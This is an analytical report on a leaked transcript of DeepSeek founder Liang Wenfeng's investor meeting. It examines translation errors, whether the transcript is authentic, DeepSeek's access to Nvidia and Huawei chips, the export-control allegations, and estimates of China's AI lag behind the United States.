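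36Kr's English version puts the first round at 500 billion yuan, ten times too much. Chinese counts large sums in *yi*, units of 100 million. The introduction by Guiji Guancha Pro, which Sinocism prints in both languages, gives the size of the round as more than 500 *yi*:

500 *yi* = 500 × 100 million = 50 billion yuan

Reading *yi* as "billion" makes the figure ten times too large. The error is easy to catch because it would mean investors put in more than 367.5 billion yuan, which the same introduction gives as the value of the whole company.

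The second error in 36Kr's version is harder for an English reader to notice. 36Kr quotes Liang as speaking of a decision "not to open source", but in the Chinese text he says DeepSeek insists on open source because its vision requires it, and he expects to publish even its strongest model. He does use the words "I don't open source", but in a sentence denying that keeping the models closed would give him the market to himself. A translator who missed the beginning of that sentence could have arrived at 36Kr's wording.

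The recognition software made an error in a passage on the same subject. In Elsewhere's version, Liang says that a traditional software company would lose its market once it had open-sourced its product (*kaiyuan le*). In the full text, the company loses its market once it "had left" (*likai le*), which makes no sense here.

The phrase "noncompliant chips" is potentially the most awkward in the transcript for DeepSeek. In Chinese it differs from "compliant chips" only by the syllable *bu* ("not"), so a one-syllable transcription error could reverse its meaning. "Noncompliant" fits the context better, since Liang is contrasting DeepSeek with larger companies that have greater need of Huawei's chips, but only the recording could confirm which he said.

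Later versions also label each passage as Liang's, an investor's or the moderator's. Their editors inferred the speakers from context, because the compiler had not separated them. The speakers are usually easy to tell apart, since the investors ask long questions and thank Liang profusely.

Parts of the conversation seem to be missing from the transcript. It has 34,000 characters for 224 minutes, or about 150 a minute, while ordinary Mandarin conversation usually runs at more than 200. Pauses, a five-minute break and a slow speaker could account for much of the difference, but so could cuts. GMT Eight reported that Liang used this meeting to ask investors not to recruit his staff, but the circulating full text contains no such request. Soon after calling the stability of his team DeepSeek's only core interest, though, he offers to help anyone, including competitors, on one condition, and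 the sentence breaks off before he says what they must not do. The request about recruitment would fit there.

Even basic details changed as people retold the story. By November, 针尖 had changed the meeting's reported date to May 2025 and increased its length to more than four hours.

### Is the transcript genuine?

Bloomberg did not verify the transcript. Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek did not confirm it, and the company had not answered the National Business Daily's questions by publication. This silence is weak evidence either way, because Liang seldom responds to anything in public. 姚 predicted on 23 July that he would not respond to the PDF.

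The best evidence that the transcript is genuine comes from an institution that had invested in DeepSeek, which told 李 and 温 that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. An investor was in a position to know, either from attending or from asking someone who had. But 李 and 温 do not name the institution, and it vouched only for the content as a whole, which is much weaker evidence than a check of all 34,000 characters against a recording would be.

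Publication by Tencent's news desk is weaker evidence that the transcript is authentic. Tencent was the largest outside investor in the first round, so publishing a forgery would have embarrassed the company. But its journalists do not necessarily consult the people who manage its investments, and sorting the text into 118 remarks does not authenticate it. NetEase is also an investor, but Guiji Guancha Pro only posts on its platform, so that version is not evidence of NetEase's view.

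*Elsewhere* reported on the meeting in June, a month before the PDF appeared, so it is very unlikely that someone made the meeting up in July. According to *Elsewhere*, Liang's remarks had been circulating ever since. This is stronger evidence that the meeting took place than that the transcript's wording is accurate, because a forger could have built a long text around a few dozen real quotations.

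The style convinced many readers that the transcript was real. 姚 compares the text with Liang's two published interviews and finds the same habit of describing the goal as enormous and himself as ordinary. In 2024 Liang denied that DeepSeek employed mysterious geniuses, and in the transcript he prefers a story about ordinary people who did something extraordinary. 姚 does not treat the resemblance as proof. People check a document less carefully when it fits a famous person's image, and the interviews would have given an imitator plenty to copy.

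The passages that don't fit Liang's public image well are more persuasive evidence that the transcript is genuine. He concedes that some departments need a strict hierarchy, though in 2024 he had described DeepSeek as having none, and he reminds investors that the company has to survive. He also says he hopes not to have to design his own chips. A forger writing in mid-July would more likely have followed the news that DeepSeek was hiring chip designers.

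Fan and Li also reported that Liang was frustrated by the online posts. A real leak would explain this well, since it would mean someone had ignored the moderator's request for confidentiality. A forgery could have angered him too, but he could have dealt with one by denying it, and no outlet has reported a denial.

The transcript is therefore very probably a record of a real meeting. It can be trusted for Liang's main arguments, which he repeats at length and which appear in every version, but it is a poor source for his exact words. A figure he gives only once, or a claim that depends on a single name, needs support from another source.

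### The reception in China

The transcript went viral on Chinese social media, where the response was largely admiring. Liang repeatedly used the word "restraint" to describe DeepSeek's low prices, its open models and its refusal to chase every market. Feng attributes the enthusiasm to a culture that values humility, discipline and long-term ambition above quick profits. Liang's most popular image compared today's business opportunities to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon, and Elsewhere used it to introduce its selection.

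Another explanation, from 姚, is that few people understand how DeepSeek designs its models, but anyone can follow a story about ordinary graduates of Chinese universities reaching the forefront of a technology. 姚 also expects the admiration to last only as long as DeepSeek's success. If the company falters, the same readers may see its restraint as commercial weakness and its lack of performance targets as bad management.

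Stock-market investors were less impressed, and some complained about High-Flyer. Many small shareholders in China believe that quantitative funds make money at their expense. They still saw Liang mainly as a hedge fund manager, despite his talk of goodwill towards the world.

Coverage abroad had a different emphasis. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) led with the reliance on Nvidia and the gap with the United States, which Elsewhere's selection had left out or mentioned only briefly.

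It is unclear whether censors, platforms or DeepSeek itself had any posts removed, and individual posts may have disappeared without anyone reporting it. There was evidently no general ban, since the National Business Daily and 凤凰网科技 published long extracts under their reporters' names, including passages on the shortage of computing power. In November the business site Huxiu also carried 针尖's essay, which discusses the leak openly.

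## What Liang said about Nvidia, Huawei and restricted chips

In the transcript, Liang gives investors unusually specific figures for DeepSeek's computing power, the number of chips it expects from Huawei, and how many Huawei chips it takes to replace one of Nvidia's. The transcription software may have got some of these figures wrong, so they are worth checking against each other and against figures published by chipmakers and analysts.

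### More money than chips

Liang said that in May 2026 DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 "H" cards, and that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. "H" presumably stands for Nvidia's Hopper generation. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* takes it to mean the H100, the best-known Hopper chip. If so, DeepSeek's computing power had grown quickly, because the 10,000 or so A100s that High-Flyer had bought years earlier have the raw computing power of only about 3,000 H100s. But Hopper also includes the H20, a chip Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, which has roughly 15% of the H100's raw power. The word "equivalent" suggests that Liang had converted a mixture of chips into one unit, but he didn't specify which chip he used as the unit.

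More machines were on their way, nearly all with Nvidia chips. Liang said he would buy as many as he could get at a reasonable price and would pay some premium, because money in the bank earned about 2% a year while an Nvidia card could earn back its cost in ten months. He doubted that DeepSeek could spend more than 20 billion yuan in 2026 because supply was limited.

Even that sum might not buy very much. In November 2026, 雷峰网's *黄仁勋归期悬而未决，买GPU的人已经不敢下单* ("With Jensen Huang's return uncertain, GPU buyers no longer dare to order") reported that the spot price of Nvidia's B300 had passed 22 million yuan ($3.3 million). The price is apparently for a server, which normally holds eight of the chips:

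20 billion ÷ 22 million ≈ 909 servers, or about 7,300 chips

Liang estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 chips of this class. Prices may well have been lower in May, before the uncertainty over Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, unsettled buyers. Even at a quarter of the November price, 20 billion yuan would have bought only about 29,000 chips, well short of the 50,000.

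### Running a model and training one

Whether Huawei could fill the gap depends on what DeepSeek uses the chips for. A trained model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole question at once, which takes a lot of calculation. In the second, called decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time. For each token they must read a large part of the model's parameters from memory, so fast memory matters more than fast calculation.

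Huawei designed a different version of the Ascend 950 for each stage. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, the 950PR, for prefill, has 128 gigabytes of memory that can transfer 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, for decoding and training, has 144 gigabytes and transfers 4 terabytes a second. Huawei scheduled the 950PR for early 2026 and the 950DT for the last quarter, so the version suited to training was still months away when Liang spoke in May.

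A company can move the running of a model to new chips gradually, by sending them a small share of users' questions, comparing the answers and switching back if something goes wrong. Problems are much more disruptive in training, where thousands of chips share the calculation for weeks and must exchange results after every step. A slow chip or connection holds up all the rest, and an undetected fault can spoil the model. Training also takes more memory than running the model, because the chips store intermediate results and several extra numbers for each parameter they are adjusting.

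Digital Citizen notes that replacing one strong chip with four weak ones makes this harder, because the four have to exchange data that could stay within a single chip. Fast links reduce the delay this causes but do not remove it.

Software is an obstacle for both uses. Engineers tune each of the ready-made routines in CUDA's libraries, known as kernels, to a particular chip. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN. 梁卡尔 (2026), in *华为追赶英伟达* ("Huawei chases Nvidia"), writes that moving an open model to Huawei's platform takes two or three person-months, while a commercial model takes ten people more than six months. Huawei advertises tools that cut adaptation to an hour. Both claims may be true if an hour is enough to get a model running and the months are spent making it fast and reliable.

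### What 16,000 Ascend chips are worth

Liang said Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 chips. He thought the large internet companies were getting more than 100,000, but did not make clear whether he meant each of them or all of them together. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the chips as Ascend 950s and suggests that the larger customers were ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Liang took the difference as a sign of how little Huawei could produce, and did not complain about it.

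By his reckoning, four Ascend 950s match one GB300, a product built around the same Nvidia processor as the B300. He used the same ratio when he estimated the cost of training the largest models, which would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. DeepSeek's allotment therefore converts as follows:

16,000 ÷ 4 = 4,000 GB300s

4,000 ÷ 50,000 = 8% of what he thought one of the largest models would need

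A GB300 is much more powerful than any Hopper chip, so these 4,000 chips are not directly comparable with DeepSeek's existing 20,000. The research group Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 delivers about half the performance of an H100, which would make Huawei's 16,000 chips equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. They would increase DeepSeek's computing power by about 40%, if Liang's "H" means the H100 and he had not already included the Huawei chips in his total. That increase would be useful, but small compared with the Nvidia purchases he described.

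The published specifications give some support to the four-to-one ratio. The table's figures for the 950DT come from Forrester, and those for the GB300 come from Nvidia's specifications. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits.

| | Ascend 950DT | One GB300 processor | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with 8-bit numbers | 1 petaflop | About 5 petaflops | 5 times |
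| Calculation with 4-bit numbers | 2 petaflops | About 15 petaflops | 7.5 times |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 2 times |
| Memory speed | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second | 2 times |
| Speed of links to other chips | 2 terabytes a second | 1.8 terabytes a second | None |

Four to one is a fair average for a mixture of work. It understates Huawei's disadvantage where calculation is the limit, as in prefill and most training, and overstates it where memory is the limit, as in decoding. The last row reflects Huawei's strategy of making up for weak chips by connecting large numbers of them. Huawei sells them in "supernodes", groups of cabinets whose chips work together almost as one machine.

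Liang was referring to these supernodes when he said Huawei could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 "in performance and price". He claimed they could do every task a GB300 system can, with the same delay. He summed up the remaining gap as a factor of four plus two years. The two years run from Nvidia's first GB200 deliveries in 2024 to Huawei's first deliveries of the 950 supernode, which he expected in the second half of 2026. But his factor of four refers to the newer GB300. 梁卡尔 dates the first B300 shipments to the second half of 2025, so Huawei was about one year behind that chip.

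Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030, a far less favourable estimate than Liang's. Much of the difference arises because Epoch compares single chips, while Liang compares whole systems and allows Huawei four times as many chips.

The extra chips cost money and electricity. Liang guessed that a Huawei system would cost 50% to 100% more than the Nvidia equivalent and said he would not mind paying even three times as much. He also told investors, in a remark that 凤凰网科技 includes in its extracts, that a company could write off Nvidia's cards over five years but Huawei's over three at most. The Ascend 950 would be fine in 2026 and acceptable in 2027, he said, and after that might use too much power to be worth running. Put together, his own figures give the following cost per year of use, relative to Nvidia's:

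(1.5 ÷ 3) ÷ (1 ÷ 5) = 2.5 times

(2 ÷ 3) ÷ (1 ÷ 5) = 3.3 times

These results leave out electricity costs. Including them would widen the gap. A buyer who can get Nvidia's chips has little financial reason to choose Huawei's. Liang said DeepSeek was buying the 950 because it hoped to help Huawei build up the software around it.

### The "noncompliant" chips

Liang also said that the bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. The transcription software may have got the word for "noncompliant" wrong, and Liang does not explain which chips he means, whose rules they break or how DeepSeek gets them.

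He may have meant chips that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The industry often calls the weakened versions that Nvidia makes for China "compliant", so a noncompliant chip would be a full-strength model. What counts as compliant has changed several times. The October 2022 rules stopped sales of the A100 and H100. Nvidia replaced them with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, but new rules in October 2023 stopped those too. Nvidia then designed the H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence even for that chip, and a few months later it agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue.

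By May 2026 the rules had loosened for some chips. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200, a Hopper chip, to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300 and GB300, remained off limits. DeepSeek may therefore have had a legal way to buy Hopper chips, and Reuters reported in January that Beijing had conditionally approved its purchase of H200s.

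The machines that arrived that spring probably did not come by this route. According to an undated reader comment on an Asia Society page, which is weak evidence, the ten approved Chinese firms had received no H200s because Beijing had told them to wait. 梁卡尔 reports that Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 0%. In November, 雷峰网's daily news digest *华为星芒限时5499元起，网友喊话再便宜500* reported that Nvidia was not selling the H200 to China, although the US treasury secretary was by then calling for an end to the restriction. If Nvidia was selling almost nothing directly, DeepSeek probably bought its new machines from middlemen, who could have been reselling stock already in China or chips brought in against US rules.

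Liang could also have been thinking of Chinese rules. Beijing has discouraged its technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, including some that Washington permits. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest companies to stop buying one model made specially for them. A chip could therefore be legal under American law but noncompliant in China. A company like Tencent, which deals with regulators constantly, would find such guidance harder to ignore than DeepSeek would.

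A more innocent possibility is that DeepSeek rented computing power abroad. In May 2026 a Chinese company could generally use chips in a Singapore data centre over the internet without a US licence. Critics called this a loophole, and Liang might loosely have called the chips noncompliant because DeepSeek could not have imported them. But his remarks do not sound like a description of renting. He talks of buying cards and waiting for machines to arrive, and says DeepSeek builds all its own clusters.

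The remark makes most sense as a reference to US rules, because that would explain the contrast with larger companies. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and ByteDance has a large business abroad, so both could lose much from US penalties. DeepSeek has no comparable exposure. US export rules also continue to apply to a chip after its first sale, so a dealer who ships a restricted chip to China without a licence breaks the rules, and a buyer who knows about the violation may break them too. Whether DeepSeek broke any law would depend on the chip, the date and the seller, none of which are identified in the remark.

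### Earlier accusations and Nvidia's answers

US officials had made the accusation long before the leak. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls and had access to large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, published in December 2024, describes training the model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

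The later accusations concerned Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. Dealers had reportedly installed the chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, let inspectors check them, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched and said that it had seen no evidence of it but followed up every tip. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the government got this information.

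Neither official gave a name or published evidence. Liang's remark would lend the accusations some support, because he would certainly know and had no obvious reason to invent it in front of investors. But the remark is a single phrase in an unconfirmed text. It does not mention Blackwell, and "some" chips could mean a few hundred or many thousands.

*DeepSeek Faces Regulatory Scrutiny After AI Chip Acquisition Leak*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, goes much further. It describes DeepSeek's purchases as illegal, treats the leak as confirmation of the US allegations and refers to regulatory scrutiny in both countries. An AI system wrote the entry from press articles, so it is not independent evidence that DeepSeek broke the law, and the OECD warns readers not to report it as the organisation's view. It is unclear whether any US agency responded to the leak itself.

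Later in the year, Congress investigated whether a different company, the Singapore cloud provider Megaspeed, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. In a written statement of 1 December, reported by 杨 (2026) in *黄仁勋：公司遵守美国出口管制，Megaspeed 未向中国转运芯片* ("Huang: company obeys US export controls, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China"), Huang said that to his knowledge Megaspeed had not done so. He said Nvidia obeyed all the rules and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Megaspeed also denied the charge. Huang's assurance covers only Nvidia's own customers and what Nvidia believed about them, so it does not rule out chips reaching Hangzhou through two or three dealers.

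Senators pressed Huang on the subject for more than three hours later that week. 虎嗅网's *特朗普改口或撤回支持，黄仁勋15小时拷问妥协，东南亚算力中转站彻底落幕* (2026), an account of the hearings, reports that he conceded there was basically no difference between a Chinese company remotely using chips in Singapore and owning them. A new US rule requires licences for such remote access, and Washington now also requires licences to export chips to several more countries in Southeast Asia. If DeepSeek did rent chips abroad in May, it would now be harder for it to do so legally.

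### The one-year forecast

Liang expected to stop depending on Nvidia eventually. He predicted that within a year, so by about May 2027, it would be clear that the "ecosystem" of Chinese chips, meaning the software and know-how that make them usable, was sound. The only remaining problem would be that China could not make enough of them. Headlines exaggerated this. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reported him as saying that Huawei could shake off Nvidia in a year. In the transcript, he tells investors that DeepSeek cannot count on Huawei's chips to train its larger future models in 2026, though it might in 2027 or 2028.

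He gave several reasons why CUDA was losing its dominance. AI can now write code, so a rival can recreate Nvidia's library of kernels with far less labour. Programmers can also write kernels in TileLang, a higher-level language whose compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, handles many chip-specific details. And AI chips no longer need to share a design with gaming graphics cards, from which CUDA grew, because the market for AI chips is now larger.

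The TileLang argument is the most concrete, because a kernel written in TileLang needs less rewriting for a new chip once someone has built a good compiler for that chip. Liang said DeepSeek's main work with Huawei was on such a compiler. He also said DeepSeek had already used TileLang to train V3 on Nvidia's hardware almost without Nvidia's software. "V3" is probably a transcription error, since DeepSeek first released TileLang kernels with V3.2, in September 2025, and its report on the original V3 describes code tuned to Nvidia's chips at a very low level. Liang calls TileLang DeepSeek's own technology, but 凤凰网科技 adds a note crediting a team at Peking University.

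The argument based on AI coding is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia's engineers can use the same tools to improve CUDA. Liang conceded that replacing Nvidia would be difficult in a normal market, where Chinese companies could buy its chips. They were switching because they had no choice. 梁卡尔 cites a forecast that Huawei would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and similarly attributes its growth more to export controls than to better products.

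DeepSeek had begun to favour Chinese chipmakers before the investor meeting. *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that DeepSeek gave them early access to V4 but withheld it from their American competitors. Chipmakers usually receive such access so that they can test and tune their chips to run a new model well from the day it is released.

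Other Chinese suppliers have benefited too. Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors, reported in August that customers had adapted V4 to its chips before the company did so itself, according to Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026). This is consistent with the software becoming easier to move between chips. But Moore Threads makes its chips largely compatible with CUDA, so its customers had less to rewrite than Huawei's would, and their success was partly due to the ecosystem that Liang expects to fade.

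The strongest evidence for the forecast came in December 2026. DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its models on Ascend chips and said that the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Serving paying customers is a much harder test than a demonstration because the service has to be fast, stable and affordable all day. Publishing the code also let other companies check it and spared them some of the work that had kept them on Nvidia. However, "substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it.

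Liang's forecast had largely come true for running models, about half a year early. DeepSeek has given no comparable account of training a leading model on Huawei's chips. Its December announcement covers only inference, which is easier to move to those chips than training. A successful training run on thousands of Ascend chips, with the cost and number of failures published, would settle most of the remaining doubt.

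His other claim, that production would be the bottleneck, has held up well. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch does not expect Chinese manufacturers to make enough of this memory for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

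In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI examined Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. It estimated that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes too few chips, and even its best ones do less work for the power they use. That inefficiency is consistent with Liang's worry about the running costs of ageing Ascend cards.

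But Liang was too generous when he said that the hardware itself had no problem. Huawei presented its next chip, the Ascend 960, in September 2026, although its roadmap from a year earlier had scheduled it for 2027. The 960 has twice the computing power and memory of the 950, but 梁卡尔 still places it about two generations behind Nvidia, between the H200 of 2023 and the B300. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow to about 17.5 times on paper by 2027. If it does, Huawei's customers will need far more than four of its chips to replace one of Nvidia's, and making them will require more factories.

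Like DeepSeek, larger companies are moving toward Chinese chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to shift part of their Nvidia budgets to them because they can no longer rely on computing power from abroad, 虎嗅网 reports, citing Reuters. MiniMax designed its M4 model with chips from Huawei and from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, in mind. These companies will compete with DeepSeek for Huawei's limited output, and in May they were already getting far more of it than DeepSeek was.

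## What Liang said about China's gap with the United States

Liang gave investors several inconsistent estimates of how far his company was behind the United States. In the full text published by Gelonghui, a Chinese financial news site, he says during an exchange about chips that "we" are perhaps 12 months behind, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12. He then simplifies the gap to two years and says "we" get there with a twentieth of America's computing power. In the next sentence, he changes the estimate to one to two years.

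Liang was probably estimating aloud, because a single misheard number would not produce five different answers in a row. A lag of 12 months fits all of the answers except the flat "two years". *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported a lag of six to 18 months, which leaves out the two-year figure.

It is also unclear whether "we" meant DeepSeek or Chinese developers in general, and whether "a twentieth" referred to all the chips a company has or to the computing power it uses to train one model. Liang called the long lag and very limited compute a "narrative" that he wanted to rewrite. He wanted DeepSeek to have more computing power relative to the Americans and to cut the lag to six months, or even three. He thought it could overtake them in a few chosen areas, but not across the board while their total compute was still an order of magnitude greater.

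Later in the meeting he sounded more hopeful. He said that Chinese AI should be roughly level with foreign AI in a year or two, and that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones before the end of 2026. He was speaking only of current methods, and added that this would not be AGI. Chinese models could replace foreign ones while still many months behind, because a replacement only has to be good enough for the customer.

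### From fewer chips to weaker models

"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Liang told the investors, according to minutes quoted by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He said that Chinese researchers work in both countries, that chance largely decided who emigrated and who stayed, and that China produces many new graduates every year. He therefore saw almost no initial difference in ability between researchers in the two countries.

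Researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A team with few chips tests fewer ideas, so its members gain experience more slowly. Liang accepted that Chinese researchers as a group were now behind the Americans for this reason, and concluded that the talent gap was fundamentally a compute gap.

The shortage also limits the size of the models. Many large models use only some of their parameters, the "active" ones, to process each token. Liang said the largest American model had about 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese models had tens of billions. American companies do not normally publish this number, so his figure is probably an estimate. He said DeepSeek could manage one training run at that size, but lacked the resources to do the necessary experiments first or to run the finished model. It would keep to sizes it could study properly, about 50 billion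 active parameters at the time. If all went well, it might start training a model with about 150 billion at the end of 2026.

Smaller models can do less, and so can the products that other companies build on them. Liang concluded that every visible difference between China and the United States, whether in talent, models or applications, comes from computing power.

He blamed the shortage partly on the difficulty of buying chips in China and partly on lower investment. American companies spent most of their money on compute, he said, and even the $100 million pay packages they offered were a small part of their spending. He also thought China divided its chips among too many companies. The United States had about three companies training leading models and China had far more, each repeating the others' work. He expected three or four to survive.

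It is plausible that running more experiments makes researchers more skilled, since much of AI research consists of trying things out, but this is hard to test. Liang offered no evidence that emigration was random. His conclusion was also convenient, because he was raising money for chips and the weakness he admitted was one that chips would fix.

### Labelled data

One of Liang's answers fits this argument badly. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, developers improve it in a stage called post-training, partly with examples that people have written, corrected or graded. Good examples, known as labelled data, are expensive because making them often requires experts.

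When asked about data, Liang at first blamed money, saying that labelling cost as much in China as in the United States and that DeepSeek could not afford it on the American scale. He said about half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves, and the company was starting with the cheaper kinds. Soon afterwards, an investor asked whether the new funding would go into post-training, and this time Liang said the bottleneck was time. In The Low Down's translation, he said OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, while Chinese companies had been working seriously on the problem for only about six months. He said DeepSeek already had enough capital to expand the work as fast as it could, and that chips weren't holding it back either. He expected Chinese developers to have largely dealt with the problem within a year.

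The two answers can just about be reconciled. A lack of money may have delayed the start of the work, and once it began, recruiting and training good labellers took time, however much DeepSeek spent.

Even so, the second answer contradicts the claim that compute explains everything. Liang said elsewhere in the meeting that data was worth almost half of a model, and that progress at this stage depended mainly on labelling. If he was right, a large part of the gap would remain for a while even if 100,000 Nvidia chips arrived in Hangzhou tomorrow. He could reply that companies with few chips had little reason to collect such data earlier, because they could not do the training runs that would use it. Compute would then be the original cause of the delay, but buying chips now would still not recover the lost time.

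Liang also described some of DeepSeek's most open-ended research as a lucky dip that anyone could try and that required ideas but hardly any chips. In his account, compute is the main cause of the lag but not the only one.

### What a twentyfold shortfall is worth in time

Liang's two years and his one-twentieth may be the same estimate in different units. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train the most advanced models grows four to five times a year. Over two years that comes to:

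4 × 4 = 16 times

5 × 5 = 25 times

If the leaders' compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a company with a twentieth of their compute has about as much as they had two years ago. The gap is 2.2 years at fourfold growth and 1.9 years at fivefold growth.

The ratio is reasonable for single training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, though it marks the figure as speculative. Its estimate for DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, is 4.2 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as many. Liang's figures for model size give the same ratio, since 800 billion active parameters is 16 times 50 billion, and the computation needed to train on a given amount of text is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters.

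But the sum converts compute into time, and says nothing yet about how good the models are. Its biggest omission is efficiency. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations, and a company training a model today can use methods that the leaders did not have two years ago. Epoch AI has estimated this gain at roughly threefold a year. Combined with compute growth of 4.5 times, it means that the leaders' effective compute grows as follows:

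4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times a year

At that rate, a twentyfold shortfall takes only about 14 months to make up. Liang may have given both "two years" and "12 to 18 months" because one is the lag in compute and the other is the lag in the models, although he did not explain his figures this way.

The 14-month estimate assumes that DeepSeek uses its chips as efficiently as its American rivals do. In 2024 Liang thought Chinese developers needed four times as much compute for the same result. If that were still true, the effective shortfall would be eightyfold and the lag about 20 months. If DeepSeek instead got 3.5 times as much as its American rivals out of each calculation, the lag would be eight months. The estimate also leaves out how companies divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers, and how much a follower saves by copying what has already worked.

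### The lag on Epoch's index

Researchers measure the lag in the models themselves with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Models master most benchmarks within one to three years, after which those benchmarks can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare old and new models even if they never took the same test. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

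The scores and dates in the table come from Epoch AI. The last column uses Epoch's rule for comparing the two countries, which is to count back to the last day when the best American model was no more than one point ahead.

| Model | Released | Score | First US model to score as high | Months behind that model | Months behind by Epoch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
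| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July version | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 7.7 | 5.9 |

When Liang met the investors on 20 May, V4 Pro was still DeepSeek's best model, so the company's lag had kept growing since that model's release. GPT-5 had by then been out for more than nine months. Of Liang's estimates, "6 to 12 months" was therefore the most accurate for publicly available models, and "two years" was much too pessimistic.

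The differences between DeepSeek's three results are too small to show a trend. Epoch's margin of error for the July version of V4 Flash spans nearly four points, which is more than three months of progress at the recent rate. By the end of July, DeepSeek had not clearly reached Liang's six-month target, although it was on the threshold by Epoch's rule. Moonshot had beaten the target, so it looks more attainable for China than for DeepSeek. Developers in both countries have released newer models since then.

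Epoch AI found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4.

In a later comparison by Epoch AI, covering January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all of the leading open models are Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries. But the method counts an open model as caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin, which favors the open models. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference was eight points, or about seven months of progress for the best models at 14 points a year.

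One comparison in the index also counts against Liang's view that compute accounts for every difference. Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, scored 146.9. DeepSeek's V3.2, released five months later, scored almost the same, though Epoch's estimates imply that Grok 4 used about 120 times as much training compute. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the difference to disappear. GPT-5 scored higher than both, apparently with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. A company can evidently use compute very inefficiently, or make up for a shortage of it with better methods and a few more months.

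### What the US government measured

On 1 May 2026, less than three weeks before the investor meeting, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its evaluation of V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models and performed at roughly the level of GPT-5. It was also the most capable Chinese model the centre had tested.

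CAISI used a method from school examinations, treating the models as students and the tasks as questions. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results together. The difference between the two determines a model's chance of solving a task. The tasks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, with each field weighted equally. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

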